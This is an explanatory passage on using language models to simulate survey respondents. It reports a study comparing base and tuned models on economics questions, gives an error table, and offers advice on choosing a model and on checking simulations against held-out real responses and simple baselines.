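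*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both ways of asking on the same 59 questions about economics from a survey of Americans. In one test, the models answered in their own words as individual respondents, and a language model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. In the other, the models directly estimated the percentage of people who gave each answer. The table gives the average error, using the same measure as Jang and colleagues' sampling test. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an even split between the answers would have an error of 0.271.

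| Model | Individual replies, base | Individual replies, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models gave far better individual replies, while the two larger tuned models gave better percentages. This probably explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies, which often used only one of the two methods. The base models' replies were still hardly better than an even split on this measure, though they clearly beat it on another that treats a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error. The base models also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them.

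### Choosing a model for a simulation

Someone who only needs to know how many people would give each answer should ask a large tuned model for the percentages. They should be more cautious if opinion is likely to be divided or if they need figures for a particular group.

Simulated interviews, repeated games and test users require individual responses that vary the way people's do, so a base model is the better starting point. If records of similar people are available, the base model is worth fine-tuning to predict their responses, as UserLM-8b shows. A practice patient must also keep to a medical history throughout a conversation, which a plain base model may fail to do. A developer could fine-tune a base model on real consultations, with the patients' consent, and compare it with a preference-tuned model given the same history in its prompt.

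Whichever model researchers choose, they should keep some real responses out of the training data and use them to measure the loss, the spread of answers and the results for each group. They should also score two simple baselines on the same responses, one that predicts an even split across the answers and one that always predicts the most common answer, because a simulation that can't beat them adds nothing.
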